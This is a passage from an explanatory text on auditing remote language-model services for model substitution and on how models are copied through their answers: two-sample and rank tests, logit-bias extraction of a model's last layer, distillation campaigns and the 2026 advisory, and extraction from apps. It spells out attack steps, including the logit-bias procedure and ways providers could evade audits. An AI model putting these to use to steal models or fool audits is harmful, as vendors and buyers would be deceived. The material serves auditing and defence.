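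A buyer with a copy of the model can't rely on its answers matching the service's exactly, even when both always choose the most likely next word. In 100 test conversations, the services' answers never exactly matched the local copy's. Different processors and software round numbers differently, which can change the word chosen, and one changed word alters everything after it.

### Comparing two samples of answers

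Since even genuine copies of a model give different answers to the same prompt, the buyer has to compare how often each answer occurs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The buyer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, measures the distance between the two sets of answers, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

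Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It takes the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, adds the average similarity between two answers from the service, and subtracts twice the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other. If $y$ and $y'$ come from the trusted copy's distribution $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ from the service's distribution $Q$, then

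$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two answers. For text, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat" match in two places.

Suppose the buyer sends the prompt "heads or tails?" four times to the trusted copy and four times to the service. The trusted copy returns heads three times and tails once, while the service returns heads once and tails three times. Let $k$ be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

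| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Matching pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the trusted copy's answers | 6 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Within the service's answers | 6 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Between the two | 16 | 6 | 3/8 |

The estimated MMD is $1/2 + 1/2 - 2 \times 3/8 = 1/4$. To see whether that is large, the buyer pools the eight answers and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 splits, 34 give an MMD of at least 1/4, so chance would produce a difference this large about 49% of the time, and the buyer has learned almost nothing. If the trusted copy had answered heads every time and the service tails every time, only 2 of the 70 splits (about 3%) would have given an MMD as large.

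### Testing hosts of open models

Real tests use longer answers, which carry more information. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each. They altered five open models by compressing them or adding a watermark to their text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median *power*, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%. It nearly always detected a completely different model, though its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

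In the summer of 2024 the team tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. The team counted a service as honest if it ran the model at either of two common levels of numerical precision, and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. Eleven services differed from the weights Meta had published. Chance can't plausibly explain that result, because fewer than one failure would be expected if all 31 services were honest.

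The test doesn't reveal why a service differs. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also unusually uniform, which a change of settings might explain. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and notes that the company had no part in the work.)

### When the substitute answers only some requests

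A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If it does so at random for a share $\rho$ of requests, the service's answers follow the distribution

$$Q = (1-\rho)P + \rho R$$

where $R$ is the substitute's distribution. MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks with the square of the share:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R)$$

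If the service substitutes another model's answers 20% of the time, the distance falls to 4% of its value under full substitution. At 10%, it falls to 1%, and the buyer would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution as reliably as full substitution.

Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the MMD test raised an alarm about as often as it would have if they had all come from the original model. On smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the compressed version. That is much worse than Gao and colleagues' results in a similar set-up, for reasons that aren't clear.

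Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more from each request by using the trusted copy more heavily. Their test works as follows:

1. Send the service an ordinary prompt once, and run the same prompt 100 times on the trusted copy.
2. Score all 101 answers by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens each word stood, using an average of logarithms.
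3. Record where the service's answer falls among the other 100. If its score is higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37.
4. Repeat with 100 different prompts and check whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

The researchers varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. With both tests limited to 100 requests to the service, they got these results for compressed models:

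| Model | Compression | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Since both tests allow 5% false alarms, a score of 0.05 means the test detected nothing. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit compression. The rank test did much better at detecting hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

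### When honest services differ

A trivial difference in formatting can make a test mistake the expected model for a different one. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on a service run by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged it every time, while the rank test rarely did. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

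Providers also change a model's answers by penalising repetition, adding standing instructions, or setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. They often do not document these choices. A vendor might also alter its answers to make copying harder. A buyer who compares the service with the trusted copy set up in only one way may mistake any of these choices for fraud.

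Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle this by looking for individual answers that stand out. Changing the temperature makes all the answers a little more or less surprising, whereas occasional substitution leaves most of them alone and makes a few very surprising. The test runs each answer through a trusted copy. For each token $t$, it calculates the surprise $s_t$ (the negative logarithm of the token's probability), the surprise $H_t$ that the copy would expect on average, and the variance $\sigma_t^2$. The score for the whole answer is

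$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The test then finds the temperature at which the scores across all answers add up to roughly zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for an alarm, the researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible set-ups and took the highest threshold that any of them required. In one set of tests the threshold was seven, so at least eight of 200 answers had to score above 3 to raise an alarm. With 10% substitution, about 20 of those 200 answers came from the substitute.

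Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 apparently honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. They also mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers from a genuine copy. The table shows how often the test detected the substitution when 10% of the answers came from a cheaper model.

| Agreed model and substitute | Answers | 200 requests | 400 requests |
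|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash | Short | 83% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the older Qwen3.6-27B | Short | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the older Qwen3.6-27B | Long | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 89% | 100% |

Across all 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, the median detection rate at 200 requests was 99%. The older Qwen model was the hardest to detect. When its answers came from the developer's own platform instead of the outside provider in the table, the test almost never detected it in long answers, even with 400 requests.

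In the same study, MMD and the rank test failed to detect the 10% substitution when they had to accept the same range of honest set-ups. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests, and the original designers might have got better results, but a test that must accept many honest set-ups will miss some dishonest ones.

The result also depends on which set-ups the buyer counts as honest. The plausible set-ups included compressed versions of the model, so a buyer who had paid for full precision couldn't use this test to check that they were getting it. When the researchers left out the set-ups that penalise repetition, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time. The researchers judged services honest from the providers' descriptions and a short check of their settings. If one of the 26 had been secretly substituting a few answers, its low alarm rate would mean the test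 had missed the cheating.

A contract could remove much of this ambiguity by stating the permitted precision, temperature and standing instructions. The buyer could then test against those settings rather than against every set-up a provider might reasonably choose.

### Providers that recognise a test

A provider can answer suspected test queries with the agreed model and everything else with a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues note that this easily defeats checks that rely on known questions, including public benchmarks and "what model are you?". The MMD test is also easy to spot because it sends each prompt many times.

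Some services return the probability of each token, which gives the buyer much stronger evidence than text alone. Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities can reveal even that a model has been compressed, though they also vary slightly with hardware and software. But a provider can evade this check by sending the correct probabilities only when it suspects a test, or by no longer providing them.

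The rank test and API-TAIL need only one answer to each prompt, so a buyer can use ordinary questions that look like its normal work. Hoque and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, ordinary inputs work better than special ones against a host that is looking for tests. The buyer could also test the answers it has already received in daily use, so that the host has no separate test traffic to recognise.

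Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider who knew how it worked. Such a provider could send the substitute only those prompts that both models tend to answer similarly. Against API-TAIL, it could presumably score the substitute's answers with the agreed model and withhold the unlikely ones, though running both models would reduce its savings. For firmer assurance, the buyer needs the provider's cooperation, for example through hardware attestation.

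### Buying a closed model through a reseller

The tests described so far require a trusted copy of the model, and API-TAIL and the rank test also require that copy's internal probabilities. Someone who buys a closed model through a reseller has neither, but may be able to compare the reseller's service with the vendor's official one.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a reseller with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It first uses the official service to find questions that the model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently, then sends the same questions to the reseller. In trials with 16 services, the method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, by the calculation used earlier for backdoor scanners.

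Requests for random numbers also work, because language models are bad at being random and each is bad in its own way. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use this in a test called IRIS, which can also estimate the share of substituted answers. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the genuine model's answers look unusual, and a share $q$ of the substitute's. If a share $f$ of the reseller's answers look unusual, the substituted share is

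$$\rho = \frac{f - \alpha}{q - \alpha}$$

For example, if $\alpha = 2\%$, $q = 50\%$ and $f = 16.4\%$, the substitute is giving 30% of the answers. In trials with commercial models, the test detected substitution at that rate 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that the test had already told apart. Estimating the substitute's share requires a sample of its answers.

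IRIS can flag a technical difference as substitution. In comparisons between providers offering the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which the IRIS paper attributes to compression and differences in low-level software. The paper also cites work on deliberate deception, in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

### Detecting change without a trusted copy

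A buyer who deals directly with the vendor of a closed model has no independent service to compare it with, but can save a set of answers and compare later ones with them. Gao and colleagues point out that their test works unchanged if the trusted sample is an earlier one from the same service.

Repeating such a test every day is expensive, so Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts whose answers change most easily. A language model gives each possible next token a score. If two tokens with scores $a$ and $b$ are well ahead of the rest, the model picks the first with probability

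$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. When the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the model raises $a$ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises only from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of requests to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%. If the first token had started a full point ahead, the model would have picked it practically every time both before and after the change.

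The B3IT method finds these near-ties without access to any scores. It sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. It then samples each of these prompts repeatedly to record how often each token appears, and repeats the sampling later to check whether the frequencies have changed. On most of the 131 services tested, which covered 78 models, it found enough suitable prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. In controlled tests, it was about as accurate as methods that need token probabilities and cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text.

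A test this sensitive also detects harmless changes, such as new processors or updated software. A buyer could run this cheap test daily and, when it detects a change, rerun a larger set of its own tasks to see whether the answers have become worse. The buyer could also ask the vendor what changed.

A buyer can sometimes also detect a change of model from the technical data that comes with each answer. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, recorded this data during 25-turn conversations through ten commercial resellers. Some services return a short code, called a system fingerprint, that usually changes when the model does. A sudden fall in the number of tokens reused from earlier in the conversation can also indicate a switch, because a new model has to process the conversation from the start. Response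 times may change too, though network traffic can have the same effect. These clues can reveal a switch if the reseller is careless, but a dishonest reseller can falsify the code and the token counts.

A buyer who compares a service only with its own earlier outputs can't detect a substitution that began before the first sample and hasn't changed since. For example, the provider may always have sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model.

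## How can a model be copied through its answers?

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers can still copy it. The answers may be enough to calculate the weights of a small, simple model. Copying a large language model usually means training another model to imitate its answers. The imitation doesn't reveal the original's weights, so it doesn't breach confidentiality in the strict sense, but the vendor can still lose sales that secrecy would have protected.

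### Exact copies and imitations

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims a copier may have. A copy has high *accuracy* if it does the job as well as the original, and high *fidelity* if it gives the same answers as the original on every input, including the mistakes.

If a vendor's heart model and a copy of it each classify 90% of recordings correctly but make their mistakes on different recordings, they disagree about 20% of recordings. The copy could still compete with the original, but a hospital could learn little about where the copy fails from testing the original. A rival vendor mostly wants accuracy, while someone who wants to slip messages past a spam filter needs fidelity, or close agreement with the original, because a message that gets past the copy must also get past the original.

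### Solving for the weights

The simplest exact attack treats each answer as an equation. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated it on logistic models, which answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. With two inputs, the probability of "yes" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

A copier who sees $p$ can undo the curve and recover the sum inside it:

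$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

This is a linear equation with three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough. Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1, and the offset $b$ is 0.5.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Answer $p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

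Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. The third column uses the unrounded probabilities. From the three-decimal answers, the copier would get 2.000, −0.996 and 0.498. If the service rounded its answers to one decimal (0.6, 0.9 and 0.4), the copier would get 1.79, −0.81 and 0.41, which still give nearly the same boundary between yes and no.

A model with $d$ inputs takes $d + 1$ queries. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic models trained on a range of public datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At the prices Google then charged, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the vendor used, so a model trained on a million patient records is as easy to extract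 as one trained on a thousand. The researchers also extracted a model running on Amazon's service, with 650 queries in 70 seconds. (They had trained it themselves in their own account, so they took nobody's property.)

### Networks with hidden layers

A neural network has more unknowns, and its equations can't be solved directly, so Tramèr and colleagues approximated a solution. They started with a guess at the weights, compared the resulting probabilities with the original model's, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent. This is ordinary training, except that the original model's probabilities replace the correct answers. They tried it on a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters.

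| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% |

According to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), equation-solving usually takes one to four queries per parameter, and the copier has to know the model's architecture. The inputs don't have to be realistic, because each one is used only to produce an equation.

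These ratios give a rough idea of how many queries it would take to copy the hospital monitor. The digit network that Gu and colleagues corrupted has about 280,000 weights. At five queries per weight, copying a network of that size would take 1.4 million queries, or 16 days at one per second. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction can take up to 100 times more queries when a model reveals only its top answer, as a monitor does by either sounding an alarm or not. That could stretch the 16 days to more than four years. The estimate extrapolates from networks over a hundred times smaller, so it indicates only the scale.

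Later attacks recover the weights themselves, not just a network that behaves the same way on tested inputs. They exploit the ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$ that many networks apply to each neuron's sum. Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\, 2x - 1)$$

Its output stays at zero until $x$ reaches 0.5, then rises by 6 for each unit of $x$. A copier who queries many values of $x$ can find the corner at 0.5 and measure the slope on each side. The copier can't tell whether the two weights are 3 and 2 or 6 and 1, but doesn't need to, because both pairs give the same output, $6\max(0, x - 0.5)$, for every $x$. In a network with many inputs, the copier finds a corner, then changes each input slightly, one at a time, on both sides of it. The differences in slope between the two sides give the neuron's incoming weights, again up to a common factor. Repeating this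 for each neuron, layer by layer, reconstructs the network.

Carlini and colleagues trace this approach to Milli and others, who in 2019 assumed that the copier could obtain the slopes directly. In 2020 Jagielski and others showed that small differences between answers work just as well, and later work extended the method to deeper networks. The method doesn't work on language models. Their inputs are tokens, which a copier can't change by a thousandth. They also contain components that the method can't handle, are vastly larger than any network extracted this way, and report scores with limited precision. A heart-signal network is much closer to the models these attacks can recover, although a copier can't measure slopes directly if the monitor only sounds an alarm. Someone holding the monitor might find it easier to attack the hardware.

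Extraction can also expose the people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model trained to recognise 40 people's faces, then used the copy on their own machine to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40. The attack took about 41,000 queries to the original model, whereas reconstructing the faces by querying it directly would have taken around 800,000. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' records therefore also has reason to limit who can query it.

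### The last layer of a language model

In 2024, two groups recovered exact details of commercial language models through their public interfaces. Both used the way these models score tokens. A model first condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the model's *width*. It then multiplies this list by a table $W$, its last layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 scores.

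Suppose a model has a width of 1, a vocabulary of three tokens, and a last layer of (1, 2, −1). The scores are (3, 6, −3) if the condensed text is the number 3, and (0.5, 1, −0.5) if it is 0.5. All possible lists of scores lie on one line through zero. A copier who collects a few of them learns from this that the width is 1, and learns the last layer, up to a scaling factor, from the line's direction.

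With a larger width, the lists fill a flat space with $h$ dimensions. The copier collects the scores for many random prompts and uses a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to count the independent directions. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's true width, and then stopped. The same calculation returns the last layer as

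$$\tilde{W} = W G$$

where $G$ is an unknown table of $h \times h$ numbers that plays the part of the unknown scale in the small example.

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. Together these were enough:

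1. Send a prompt and note the most likely token, $R$.
2. Send it again with a large bonus $B$ on four other tokens, which lifts them into the top five.
3. For each of the four, compare its log-probability $y_i$ with $y_R$. The difference between the original scores is $z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$. If the bonus was 20 and the token now stands 8 above $R$, its original score was 12 below.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens until the whole vocabulary is covered.
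5. Do the same for more than $h$ prompts, then apply the decomposition.

With OpenAI's permission, the team ran the attack on five of its models. The table gives four of them.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width (dollars) | Cost of the whole last layer (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
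| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct and asked the team not to publish those of the two newer models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They spent less than $1,000 to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it holds about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it and no immediate practical use for the weights they had taken. But they were worried that they could recover any weights at all from a commercial model through its public interface.

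OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to the attack. A provider can remove logit bias, or let customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores. It can also refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. The attack is therefore specific to the interfaces of early 2024, and the complaints vendors made in 2026 concern imitation, not the recovery of weights.

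A vendor can protect its last layer by hiding the scores, but this also takes away some of the best evidence a buyer can have about which model a remote service is running. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the property of the scores that causes the leak also lets a customer detect certain updates to a model, and even identify which model produced a single full list of scores.

### Distillation at scale

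*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. To distil a language model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes a second model to write similar ones. Vendors often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The method needs only text, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

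| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |

According to this account, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could steer the training of another model. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from results alone. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

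Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the requests used for copying with other customers' ordinary requests.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also competes with the accused companies, and the same post argues for export controls on chips. Other vendors have described similar activity. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Google found one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and that OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek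 and about networks of unauthorised resellers.

### The September 2026 advisory

The American government took up these accusations on 8 September 2026, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. It says they took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining this data.

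Part of the advisory's chronology conflicts with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so they can't have contributed to the first V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period in which the advisory says the copying took place.

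GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough, so the main accusation against DeepSeek could still be true. But the list also includes models that couldn't have helped train the first versions, so a reader can't use it to judge how much R1 relied on American models. The list for Moonshot oddly includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI lets anyone download that model's weights, so Moonshot would not have needed to evade any restrictions to use it.

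The advisory says that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this claim is an inference, that the advisory presents no direct evidence for it, and that it is weaker than a claim of state direction.

China rejects the accusations. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesman who called them a "deliberate attack" on the country's progress in AI. The Commerce Ministry calls them baseless in a reply translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. The ministry describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, says that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatens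 countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The charge of double standards has some support. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. American vendors also face lawsuits over their training material, and Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one over pirated books. These cases don't answer the narrower complaint about fraudulent accounts. Using false accounts to distil a model whose terms forbid it is different from distilling one whose licence allows it.

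### Limits, account checks and hidden reasoning

A limit on queries per account does little against either kind of copying. An attacker can copy a logistic model with 41 queries, which any useful limit would allow. The campaigns that Anthropic describes used 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, and a busy customer could send that many. To counter such campaigns, the vendor has to recognise that the accounts belong together.

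A vendor can look for shared payment details, synchronised timing and similar prompts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once. The agencies also recommend that vendors strengthen identity checks and share warning signs with each other, since each sees only part of a campaign. These measures make copying more expensive, but a reseller can open a new account when a vendor closes one.

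Vendors can also hide a model's reasoning, the working it writes before its answer. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning, which makes it less useful for training another model. Copiers respond by asking the model for the full text or a plausible reconstruction of it. Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages honest buyers, because the full working can help explain why a model gave a wrong answer.

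Adding random noise to the outputs makes extraction harder, but enough noise also makes the answers less accurate. Defences at the query interface also can't stop someone who copies the model using answers it gave to other users. Tom's Hardware reports that developers have bought conversation logs from services whose users were legitimate.

### Altered answers

The advisory's most contentious recommendation is that vendors subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security, a vendor can vary the style, reach correct answers by different lines of reasoning, limit the depth of reasoning, or route suspects to a weaker model without telling them. An honest user who is wrongly suspected loses little from changes of style, but shallower reasoning or a weaker model can make the answers worse.

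A hospital that uses a remote language model to summarise patients' records can show several of the warning signs of copying. It sends the same instruction with thousands of different records, day and night, and its traffic jumps on the day the system goes live. If the vendor flags it by mistake and switches it to a weaker model, the hospital is a victim of model substitution. It now relies on a model it did not approve, so its acceptance tests no longer apply. When the summaries begin to omit things, its staff will probably look for the fault in their own records or instructions.

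Some tests for model substitution rely on many repeated or random prompts, so a buyer who runs them to check the service may look more like a copier. The vendor's countermeasure can also affect a buyer who goes through a reseller, if the reseller's accounts also carry a copier's traffic. To that buyer, the countermeasure would look like cheating by the reseller.

Even if a vendor wrongly flags only 0.1% of a million honest accounts, 1,000 customers get altered answers. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its detection systems. The Next Web points out that a customer flagged by mistake has no way to know. The agencies say vendors should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about altered answers, but this doesn't help an ordinary buyer who tests the service for its own purposes.

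Vendors have a reasonable case for secrecy. A copier who learns that it is getting worse answers can move to another account, which is SecureWorld's reason for not telling suspects. Vendors can also reply that they look for coordination between accounts, not just heavy use, so a hospital with one verified account should rarely raise an alarm. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that make answers less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but it doesn't explain how it would confirm this for a customer it had wrongly classified.

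Secrecy may also protect vendors less than this argument assumes. The NSA, CISA and FBI themselves say that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so a large copier may notice the change sooner than a hospital that trusts its supplier. Openly blocking a suspicious account also alerts the copier, but a hospital blocked by mistake knows immediately, can complain, and doesn't keep using inferior summaries in the meantime. A vendor could make silent changes only when they leave the answers correct, and block or question the customer when it wants stronger protection.

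### What a distilled copy reproduces

A distilled copy reproduces the original's behaviour on the kinds of prompts the copier used. If these were mostly programming tasks, the copy may program nearly as well as the original but be no better at law or medicine than it was before distillation. It doesn't contain the original's weights, and it can have a different architecture and size. It can also pick up the original's mistakes, since the copier trains it on wrong answers along with right ones.

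A copied model often lacks the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a copier can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. One likely reason is that a copier collects useful answers and has little use for refusals. Some safeguards are also separate software that screens requests, and training on the model's answers can't reproduce that software.

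An exact copy of a model's weights inherits any backdoor in the original. A copy distilled from the model's answers usually does not, as with the imitations that Haselhorst and colleagues train to expose hidden behaviour. A distilled copy can inherit the backdoor if the trigger appears while the copier is recording the answers, as in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments with planted web pages.

A distilled copy also reflects the original only as it was when the copier collected the answers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that distilled models' abilities may not last as vendors get better at blocking distillation. This is a prediction by an interested party, and a finished copy doesn't get worse when the vendor cuts off access. But a company that depends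 on copying needs new answers each time the original improves, which would explain why MiniMax redirected its traffic so quickly.

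## Can a vendor keep a model secret on a buyer's machine?

Confidentiality here means that the buyer can run the model on its own hardware without learning the weights or architecture. A vendor can make the model harder to copy, but it can't count on stopping a skilled buyer who is willing to open the machine. The processor needs the weights, or a disguised version that gives the same results, to run the model, so the machine always holds a usable copy.

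### What researchers found in phone apps

Phone app developers hand models to millions of strangers, often without protecting them. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. The developers of 602 of these (41%) had not encrypted the models, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app. Only 26% of the machine-learning apps on Google Play protected their models, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

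The researchers then tried to extract encrypted models from apps running on their own phones. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so they used Frida, a common tool for inspecting running programs, to copy large blocks of memory just before the app released them. They recognised models by layer labels such as "conv1" and "relu", or by the size of the block, which usually matched the size of the encrypted file. They report that this worked for 66% of the apps with encrypted models. Some vendors had encrypted a model several times or also encrypted the code around it, but the decrypted model still ended up in memory.

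Many developers license models from the same few vendors, so 18 extracted models affected 347 apps, which Sun and colleagues put at 43% of all apps with protected models. The 66% figure therefore probably covers only the apps they ran. They also found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence used by 12 companies, and took this as a likely sign of illegal use.

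These proportions may well have changed since 2020, but the extraction method still matters because it relies on a basic limit of encryption rather than a particular developer's mistake.

### What encryption at rest protects

With *encryption at rest*, a model's file stays encrypted in storage and the device decrypts it only to run it. Decryption adds some computing time when the model loads but doesn't affect accuracy. Encryption protects the file during download or on a lost backup, provided the key is stored elsewhere. If a contractor copies the update file for the hospital's heart monitors, the copy is useless without the key.

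An engineer who can read the monitor's memory while it runs doesn't need the decryption key, because the memory already holds the decrypted weights. Some vendors check a customer's licence before releasing the key, but a paying buyer passes that check.

### Learning a model from memory traffic and power use

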